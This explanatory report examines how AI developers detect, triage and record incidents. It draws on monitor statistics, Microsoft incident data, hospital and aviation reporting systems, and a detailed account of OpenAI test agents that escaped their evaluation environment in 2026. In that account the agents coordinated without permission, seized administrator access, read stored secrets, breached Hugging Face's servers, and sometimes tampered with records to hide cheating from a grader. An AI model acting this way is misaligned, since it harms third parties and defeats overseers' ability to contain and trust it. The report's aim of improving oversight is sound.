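| Monitor only sessions that can alter live systems | These are 5% of sessions but include 16 of the 20 serious ones | 14 | 100 | 19 hours |

A stricter threshold is the simplest remedy. It halves the work but misses four additional serious sessions a week, which makes it the worst remedy on these numbers.

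The second model does much better. The company can use a slow, expensive one because it has to examine only about 2,000 sessions instead of 2 million. But it may share the first monitor's weaknesses. If an agent gives a plausible excuse, the second model may accept it and dismiss the alarms that matter most.

Concentrating on agents with dangerous permissions saves the most time, because serious sessions are more common among them. But it would miss an agent that had permission only to read private data and leaked it. A company could apply the full monitor to high-risk sessions and a stricter threshold to the rest.

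Reviewers can also group similar alerts. If a harmless quirk in one customer's software sets off 300 alarms, a reviewer can dismiss them together, but might dismiss a real incident among them. Sidhu and colleagues would therefore forbid any rule that hides high-severity alerts or new types of anomaly. They also recommend that companies set tolerable error rates in writing and readjust their monitors after each major change to a model.

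The company can't easily tell whether a monitor catches 90% of serious sessions, because it doesn't see the ones the monitor misses. Random checks help little because, with two missed sessions among nearly 2 million, a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions has about a 1% chance of including either. The company can plant sessions with known misbehaviour and count how many the monitor flags, though planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

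OpenAI has released some figures for the monitor on its staff's coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, or roughly 50 a week, raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. A small team could review that many with care. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system, and none of the real sessions reached the highest severity level. The low number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor wasn't very sensitive.

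### What people report and monitors miss

Reports from people provide another check on the monitors. Chen and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's incident records for generative AI cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from its other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in the generative AI services, compared with only 13.7% in the other services.

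Part of the gap is probably due to how new the AI services were. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from older products. Their monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in the other services.

Some AI failures are also hard for an ordinary monitor to detect. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, the main symptom was what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, in which the service returned an answer without an error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had misfired. For example, a worn-out chip could make a model produce gibberish. A monitor that counts failed requests would miss this, though a user would notice it immediately.

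In the AI services, people's reports were also more reliable than monitors' alerts. False alarms made up 6.6% of the incidents people reported and 11.0% of those monitors raised. In the other services, monitors had a slightly lower false alarm rate than people, 3.8% compared with 4.8%.

The monitors' 11.0% is hard to compare with the much worse 99% in the agent example because the two monitors do different jobs. One of Microsoft's monitors opened an incident when more than 4% of a service's requests failed within an hour, which is easy to define and count. Defining when an agent has exceeded its instructions is much harder, and such events may be far rarer than failed requests.

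Reports from people took longer to resolve than alerts from monitors. Staff had to pass 14.3% of people's reports to a different team, compared with 9.3% of monitors' alerts. The alerts often named the faulty service and linked to a troubleshooting guide, which helped engineers resolve them faster. An AI developer could give user complaints some of this advantage by automatically attaching the session's log, if the user agrees.

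Generative AI incidents took 72% longer to resolve than other incidents on average, and they took longer for every type of fix. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because they are hard to diagnose. An odd answer can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse, and a different team handles each.

The findings come from one company, and the data end before coding agents were in wide use. Most of the serious incidents were slow or failed services, not models that misbehaved. The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, so it excludes those that nobody noticed and any that staff noticed but were reluctant to report.

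### Using language models to classify incidents

Someone has to classify every entry in the log, and a language model could do much of this work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial. Two experts independently classified reports of 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database by severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, broad type of risk and narrower subtype. After the experts resolved their disagreements, the researchers compared the classifications of eight language models with the agreed ones.

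For severity and EU risk level, MIT measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before they conferred, the experts scored 0.56 on EU risk level and only 0.31 on severity of harm. Researchers conventionally call a score of 0.31 "fair".

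Several models matched the agreed answers on severity, cause and broad type of risk at least as well as the experts had matched each other. The models were much worse at assigning EU risk levels, where four of the eight scored below zero. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications.

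That result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers based the clarifications on errors in 10 incidents and then tested them on the same 10, so the improvement may not carry over to new cases. With so few incidents, changing one answer can move a score by 10 percentage points. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because an answer that two experts have discussed is likely to contain fewer slips than either expert's first attempt.

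When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. If a company used a model as inconsistent as Haiku for triage, the classification of an event would often depend on chance.

For a company's own log, the experts' disagreement about severity may be the most important finding. The severity level determines whether anyone calls the incident lead, so two competent reviewers could handle the same event very differently. Written criteria with worked examples would help reviewers rate events more consistently. A company could also have a model and a person rate each event separately, and send the event to a senior reviewer if either rates it as severe. This would catch some underrated events but also cause more false escalations.

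### What developers disclose about their own processes

Outsiders know little about how well developers' logs work. Most of the evidence is plans and survey answers. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that about half described a dedicated system for responding to and investigating incidents. Amazon referred to round-the-clock security centres and procedures for escalating AI safety incidents. Microsoft listed specialised roles, such as crisis managers and forensic investigators. OpenAI and Cohere mentioned response plans but gave no operational details.

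These documents may understate what companies do internally, or they may describe procedures that staff seldom follow. In its winter 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans, including how it would respond to a safety incident.

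The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises Anthropic's incident procedure. Staff identify possible incidents through several channels and decide whether they meet the legal definitions. They notify the AI Incident Commander, assemble a team of experts and report to the authorities by the legal deadline. A written procedure with a named role is more than a general promise to respond, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic has used the procedure or how quickly the commander hears of an event.

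The index also asked companies which emergency measures they had in place. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, selected every option, including a 24-hour duty roster, a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. Z.ai reported these measures itself and had not published a safety framework against which anyone could check them. Anthropic answered by referring to its published documents.

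OpenAI described formal plans, escalation thresholds and staff on call, but did not mention a drill in its answer. However, it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, which is better evidence of how it acts in practice than a drill would be. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI can reverse a release once it has decided to, but is weaker evidence that it can recognise a problem quickly.

The companies' commitments to warn the authorities were looser. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests put a model above its own threshold for unacceptable risk. State law would not necessarily require notification either, since a worrying test result is not by itself a critical safety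 incident. The index's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI changed parts of its process after that breach.

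## The warnings OpenAI had before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a detailed account of what its staff had noticed beforehand and how they had responded. Companies rarely disclose this much about an internal failure, so the breach is a good case for studying how incident tracking works in practice.

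The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it relied on the test environment to contain them. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI states in its technical report that between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

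OpenAI had three warnings before the breach began. Two more signals followed before it understood what had happened.

| Date | Signal | Timing | Main weakness in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | About six weeks before the breach | Escalation, and perhaps recording |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | 14 days before | Triage |
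| July 5 | An alert and an outage led responders to a compromised internal service | 6 days before | Analysis of the cause, and the decision to restart |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 days after it began | Detection |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to internal accounts | 8 days after it began | Speed of stopping the agents |

### Late May: a team sees the behaviour

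OpenAI's agents got software from an internal service. In May the agents began using it to leave each other messages, although many were supposed to work alone. By May 26 some had also reached the internet from environments that should have blocked access. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent both leaving messages and reaching the internet.

Detection therefore worked at the first opportunity. The agent had exceeded its permitted bounds, so a company with a broad definition of "incident" would already count this as one, even though nobody had been harmed.

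What the team did next is less clear. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that OpenAI took no action to shut anything down. The leaders who handled a related incident on July 5 didn't know that the message board existed. Perhaps the team never wrote the observation down, or recorded it somewhere that security staff didn't look, or told a manager who didn't pass it on. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy.

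The team may also have seen the behaviour as a training problem, because models often find unintended ways to score well and researchers routinely correct them. A security engineer might have called the same behaviour an intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, which makes it easy for each group to assume the other is responsible.

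### June 27: on-call staff let the run continue

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and learned that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders correctly identified the event as real and found its source, but underestimated its severity. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so behaviour that would look like an attack elsewhere can look like a successful test. Tracing the alert to a known evaluation may therefore have reassured them. They needed to ask whether the agents were attacking the practice target or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

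The investigation also seems to have been too shallow. Agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the day before, but responders apparently didn't discover this until July 5. If they had known at the time, continuing the run would have been much harder to justify.

OpenAI said that on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which leaves it unclear who had the authority to decide. If on-call staff could only advise, the decision may have rested with the researchers running the evaluation, who had the strongest reason to continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

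### July 5 to 7: a security fix and a restart

Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked the internal service offline. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They opened a security incident, shut the service down the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they closed the known route to administrator access, and OpenAI told the service's maker about the flaw. The cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

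Much of this was good security work. Staff recorded the event, and somebody had the authority to shut down a shared service. But staff treated the event mainly as a software weakness, when it also revealed a flaw in the models. Agents that couldn't finish a task tended to look for ways around their limits, and repairing one service didn't change that. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, so the repair may have looked sound. Within minutes of midnight UTC on July 8, agents were online again by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

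OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response were unaware of the message board and its significance. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, on June 27, and another team had seen it in use about a month before that. This is the clearest failure of recording or escalation in the sequence. If the June 27 event had been in a shared log and linked from the July 5 record, the leaders would have known that the agents had been cooperating without permission for some time, and could have asked why they kept doing so before approving a restart.

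### July 16 to 21: Hugging Face finds the breach first

OpenAI didn't notice the breach while it was happening. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It had reported the attack to local police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

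The failure here was in detection. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read agents' chains of thought, one of its best monitoring methods, on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents. But OpenAI says these monitors were not running on these evaluations, which involved some of its least restricted agents.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had described an autonomous attacker that carried out more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI had been running large numbers of hacking agents, and 12 days earlier it had found that some of them had compromised an internal service. Someone who knew all this might have asked whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's own agents. By July 20, Hugging Face's evidence included the address of OpenAI's internal service. If Hugging Face already had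 that evidence on July 17, the two companies could have answered the question three days sooner by comparing what they knew.

The next alert came from inside OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

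At first nothing connected this alert to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation. In its first statement, published the next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had discovered the breach.

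OpenAI quickly made the connection and disclosed it, but took longer to stop every model involved. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the breach, and on July 25 it halted training and use of the main one. On July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family. People with the authority to stop a model also need a complete list of where it is running.

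### How much was clear only in hindsight

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it used the stronger wording "should have", conceding that staff had enough information to act.

There is a reasonable case for the weaker wording, because OpenAI's staff saw the five signals that mattered among many others and without the benefit of hindsight. If, for example, pausing an evaluation delays research by one day and a breach delays it by 30, pausing is worthwhile when an alert has more than a 1-in-30 chance of leading to a breach. But if staff receive 60 similar alerts and only one precedes a breach, pausing for all of them would lose 60 days to save 30. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many alerts like the one on June 27 its responders investigated and dismissed without any bad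 result, so outsiders can't tell how unusual it looked.

These figures are illustrative, though a 30-day loss is plausible. OpenAI paused some of its most important training after the breach, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The calculation also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. A developer that counted harm to other companies would pause at a lower probability.

Nguyen and colleagues reject the hindsight defence. They describe a 64-day series of management failures, from the observation on May 26 to the shutdown of the last model on July 29. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from the people who set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some workloads and decided when to restart. They are right that people made those decisions, but their description of the June 27 alert as "overridden" is harsher than the known facts support,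 since responders investigated the alert before giving their advice.

The defence is strongest for the late-May observation, when a team may have seen only one agent behaving oddly. It is weaker for June 27, because responders knew that agents were using OpenAI's own service to move around its network. It is weaker still for July 5, because by then responders had found an administrator-level compromise. That was enough to conclude that the agents had gone well beyond their test, even if nobody could foresee an attack on Hugging Face. A cautious company would have found out why this had happened before running the evaluation again.

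### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The procedure has three main parts.

The first is a set of severity-based triggers that specify which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security controls. The first two cover what the team saw in late May, so under the new procedure the team should not have to decide whether such behaviour is worth reporting.

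The second part names the teams that must take part in a response. This should help when an event looks like a training problem to one group and a security problem to another.

The third part specifies who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify affected companies and approve a restart. If this had been in place on July 7, a named person would have had to approve restarting the cyber evaluations. That person could still have approved it without knowing about the message board, so the second and third parts depend on a good log.

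OpenAI has also connected its chain-of-thought monitors to an alert system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the default that seems to have applied on June 27, when the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the run, but their own investigation had shown that it was real. But the rule would have applied only if the alert had counted as severe, and they misjudged its severity.

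If the notification had taken 30 minutes and the decision another 30, responders would have paused the agents by about 13:03 UTC on July 19, before the agents read the stored secrets at around 14:43. But staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only after some investigation, and until then they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or evaluation task, which would let responders stop a wider group of agents while they looked for the source.

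The rule could also create pressure to dismiss alerts. A researcher whose experiment is about to stop has a reason to argue that the alarm is false, and a tired responder may agree. OpenAI requires a "conclusive" finding, which is a high standard, but someone would need to review the dismissed alerts to check that staff are meeting it. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a shutdown automatically.

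When OpenAI published these measures on August 26, it was still developing the severity triggers and the shutdown tools. The paging system was in place, and OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. None of the reforms clearly covers a signal like the one on July 16, when the first news of an incident came from its victim. A simple addition would be to check recent agent activity whenever another company reports an attack that an AI agent might have carried out.

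OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on the same incident but might not catch a different failure as early. The estimate also depends on agents stating their plans openly in their chains of thought, as many did here.

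On June 27, OpenAI had two weeks' warning of the breach, but the run continued. Even a day's warning would have been enough only if someone had acted on it, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the improved monitors.

### The incidents that came out later

More incidents involving OpenAI's agents became known between July and September. On July 28, OpenAI reported a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, including four accounts involved in the Hugging Face breach. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case from May in which agents had hijacked a German website. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models. Some of that activity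 was "agent spam", OpenAI's term for agents posting material on other organisations' sites. The company still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe case.

OpenAI was still reviewing past activity and said the work would require significant time and resources. This was partly because staff had to search the records of millions of model runs for events that nobody had logged as incidents at the time. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue". Staff looking for compromised systems might easily overlook an agent that had only posted on somebody's website.

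Some of the delay may have been in disclosure rather than discovery. Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the German website but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the EU's deadline.

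Nguyen and colleagues write that by November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the breach. They add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The inquiries may establish what happened to the late-May observation, which the outside investigation that OpenAI commissioned did not cover.

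### Whether state law required a report

Only one of the three state incident laws, California's SB 53, was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that it may not have covered the breach. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, and some later evidence bears on their argument.

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so Arnold and Llerena set aside the three kinds of critical safety incident that require harm. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. They divide this definition into three elements, all of which must be present for an incident to qualify.

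The first is deception. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which might qualify. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The August report strengthens the case for deception, because OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to tamper with records of their work to hide cheating from an automated grader. But it found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, and none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors used. Whether this behavior qualifies may therefore depend on whether an automated grader is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

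The second element requires the deception to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking against a practice target in a controlled environment, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so they conclude that this element is arguably met.

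The third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that an agent able to hack without human direction is potentially more dangerous, but note that the same is true of most improvements in AI. They also think this breach was a long way from mass injury or enormous property damage. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause a loss of control. A regulator could quote those words to argue that there was a duty to report, but a general warning about AI doesn't show that this incident met a legal threshold.

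At a hearing on August 10, before the technical report came out, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

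Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular, because officials often can't tell whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether an event shows a greater risk, until they have the details that a report should provide. Even in a mandatory report, OpenAI would not have had to say whether it had seen similar incidents before, which was one of the questions Arnold and Llerena asked in July. OpenAI answered that question voluntarily a month later.

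They propose requiring brief reports on a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and failures of safety or security, even if nobody was harmed. Many of these reports would have relaxed deadlines so that staff could deal with the problem first. Such reports would help governments learn from incidents but would often arrive too late to prevent the next one. If SB 53 had covered the compromise that responders found on July 5, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the breach ended. A report on the late-May observation would have been due around June 10, early enough for officials to ask questions, but OpenAI could have filed it only if the team that saw the behaviour had told whoever files the reports.

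## Why incidents go unrecorded

The OpenAI team that saw an agent exceeding its limits in late May may never have written the observation down. Staff in any organisation can have reasons to keep something out of the record, and one common explanation is legal:

1. Courts and regulators can demand a company's written records.
2. Opponents can use those records against the company or the person who wrote them.
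3. Staff therefore write less down.
4. The company therefore learns less from its failures.

Courts and regulators do have this power, and some people keep quiet because of it. But evidence from hospitals suggests that many events go unrecorded for more ordinary reasons, which legal protection would not address.

### The legal risk of a written record

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and an incident log is an obvious request. Regulators can demand records too. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things.

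Suppose the developer whose agent deleted the online shop's orders had logged a similar deletion three months earlier. If nobody acted on that entry, the shop's lawyers could use it to show that the developer knew of the danger. But if the developer had promptly added a safeguard that then failed in the shop's case, the entry would help show that the developer took reasonable care.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that reporting incidents to a federal database could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because a record of learning from incidents is evidence of diligence. Both could be right, depending on what a company does after a warning. Warnings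 that the company may not act on carry the most legal risk, and a safety team particularly needs to keep them.

Evidence of an unlogged incident may survive in staff messages and session records, and the victim may have its own records, as Hugging Face did.

Employees who report incidents also take a personal risk. Drawing on studies from other industries, Wei and Heim say a primary reason people don't report is fear of being identified and then facing reprisals or damage to their reputation. This fear persists even in anonymous systems. OpenAI reportedly fired three researchers who had raised alarms, which could discourage their colleagues from reporting, whatever the reason for the firings.

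### How much hospital reports miss

Some of the best measurements of under-reporting come from hospitals, where researchers can search patients' charts for harm that nobody reported. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), began with 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and physicians examined the suspicious ones. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

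HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems. Every hospital that replied had such a system, but of the 293 events the hospitals answered for, they had recorded only 40, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The true rate may be somewhat higher than 14%, because some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of liability.

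Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records from three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes. In the most thorough method, trained reviewers searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they looked more closely, and a physician had to sign off on the findings.

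Of the 393 events the three methods found, 354 came from chart review, 35 from an automated screen of discharge codes, and four from the hospitals' voluntary reports. American Medical News (2011) published a breakdown by severity, in which chart review found four deaths and the voluntary reports included none. Three leading hospitals can't represent a whole country, so the 1% in this study is a weaker guide than HHS OIG's 14%. Both studies also miss any harm that left no trace in the chart.

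HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of the harm events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, according to Advisory Board (2025). They had missed 86% in the first study, but the follow-up also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often caught events by reviewing records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from hospitals searching for harm rather than from staff reporting it more often.

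### Why hospital staff didn't report

For the 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each missing event. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought that staff had not seen them as reportable, perhaps because nobody had made an obvious mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so often that it seemed normal. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually report, and the administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed that a colleague would file the report.

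Fear of legal action is not among these reasons, though administrators may not know what a nurse was afraid of, or may not want to tell an inspector. But the pattern of reporting also suggests that fear was not the main cause. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall can lead to a lawsuit just as an infection can, but falls are often a focus of hospitals' safety work.

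AI companies probably overlook some incidents for similar reasons. Researchers see models exploit loopholes in tests so often that one more case may not seem worth recording, and an agent that gets the right result by breaking a rule leaves no obvious error. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that staff must escalate would help with this even if fear of lawsuits never stopped anyone from recording an incident.

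The hospital percentages themselves don't carry over to AI. A nurse who reports harm may be admitting a mistake, whereas a researcher who reports an agent's behaviour usually isn't. Automated monitors can also raise an alert without a person reporting anything. But an AI developer may delete a session's logs after 30 days, and harm from a chatbot's advice usually happens where no employee can see it.

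Chart review itself would carry over better. A developer could search stored sessions for triggers, such as a user asking an agent to undo its work or a customer restoring a backup. It could then check how many of the real incidents it found were already in the log.

Recording more incidents would not guarantee that a company learns more, because it may ignore the records. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events in the 2012 study, and only five led to changes in policy. In the follow-up, they investigated 17 of the 48 recorded events for which HHS OIG had enough information.

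### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

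The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wanted to collect and share such warnings. NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001) explains that the FAA recognised people would hesitate to confide in an agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976.

Suppose a pilot descends too low by mistake and reports it to NASA. An analyst removes anything that could identify the pilot but keeps the details of the event. If the report points to a wider hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can correct it. The FAA cannot use the report in an enforcement action, under a rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*.

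The FAA may still learn of the violation from another source, such as radar data. In that case it can make a finding against the pilot, but it waives the penalty if the pilot meets four conditions. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators, lists them:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
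- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA's reporting system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has issued over 8,150 alerts from about 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system of the same design for US railways, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may behave more like railways than airlines, since competition makes them reluctant to share technical details.

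The Aviation Safety Action Program is a closer model for a company's own log. Airline employees submit reports to a committee made up of the employer, the FAA and a union or other staff representative. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee typically develops corrective actions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. AI companies have almost no unions, so they would need another way to represent staff.

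### Legal privilege in hospitals

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its reports and analyses of harm to a patient safety organisation, which studies them and advises on prevention (HHS OIG, *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, 2025). With limited exceptions, nobody can use a subpoena or a lawsuit to obtain this material. Regulators and health insurers can't act as patient safety organisations.

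Even so, some hospitals don't trust the privilege. HHS OIG heard that state courts interpret it differently and that hospitals fear punishment if federal agencies see their reports. In 2022, only three patient safety organisations sent data to the national database. In an earlier HHS OIG survey, *Patient Safety Organizations*, 80% of participating hospitals said the feedback had helped prevent harm. But medical care harmed 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018, so any national improvement has been small.

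The main objection to such protection is that it can shield negligence. Experts at a patient safety group told HHS OIG that a hospital could report an event solely to hide it from the patient's family. HHS OIG didn't establish whether hospitals do this, but they have an incentive to.

The Act protects the analysis but not the underlying facts. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, billing information or other original documents, so an injured patient's lawyer can still use them to prove what happened. Aviation's exceptions depend more on the event and the person's conduct. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the relevant agencies with the reporter's identity attached, and deliberate violations don't qualify for the penalty waiver. A careless pilot may avoid a penalty, but the FAA can still record the violation, which rules out another waiver for five years.

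A similar privilege for AI could protect a root-cause analysis while still letting courts obtain prompts, tool calls and session logs. But developers hold most of these records and often decide how long to keep them. Lawmakers would need to pair the privilege with a duty to preserve the records, or an injured customer might be unable to prove a case.

### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

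These provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor or product engineer who notices something odd may have to rely on other employment law. The late-May observation at OpenAI might not have been covered either, because an agent leaving messages for other agents did not obviously threaten a catastrophe, and most entries in a good log would be even less serious.

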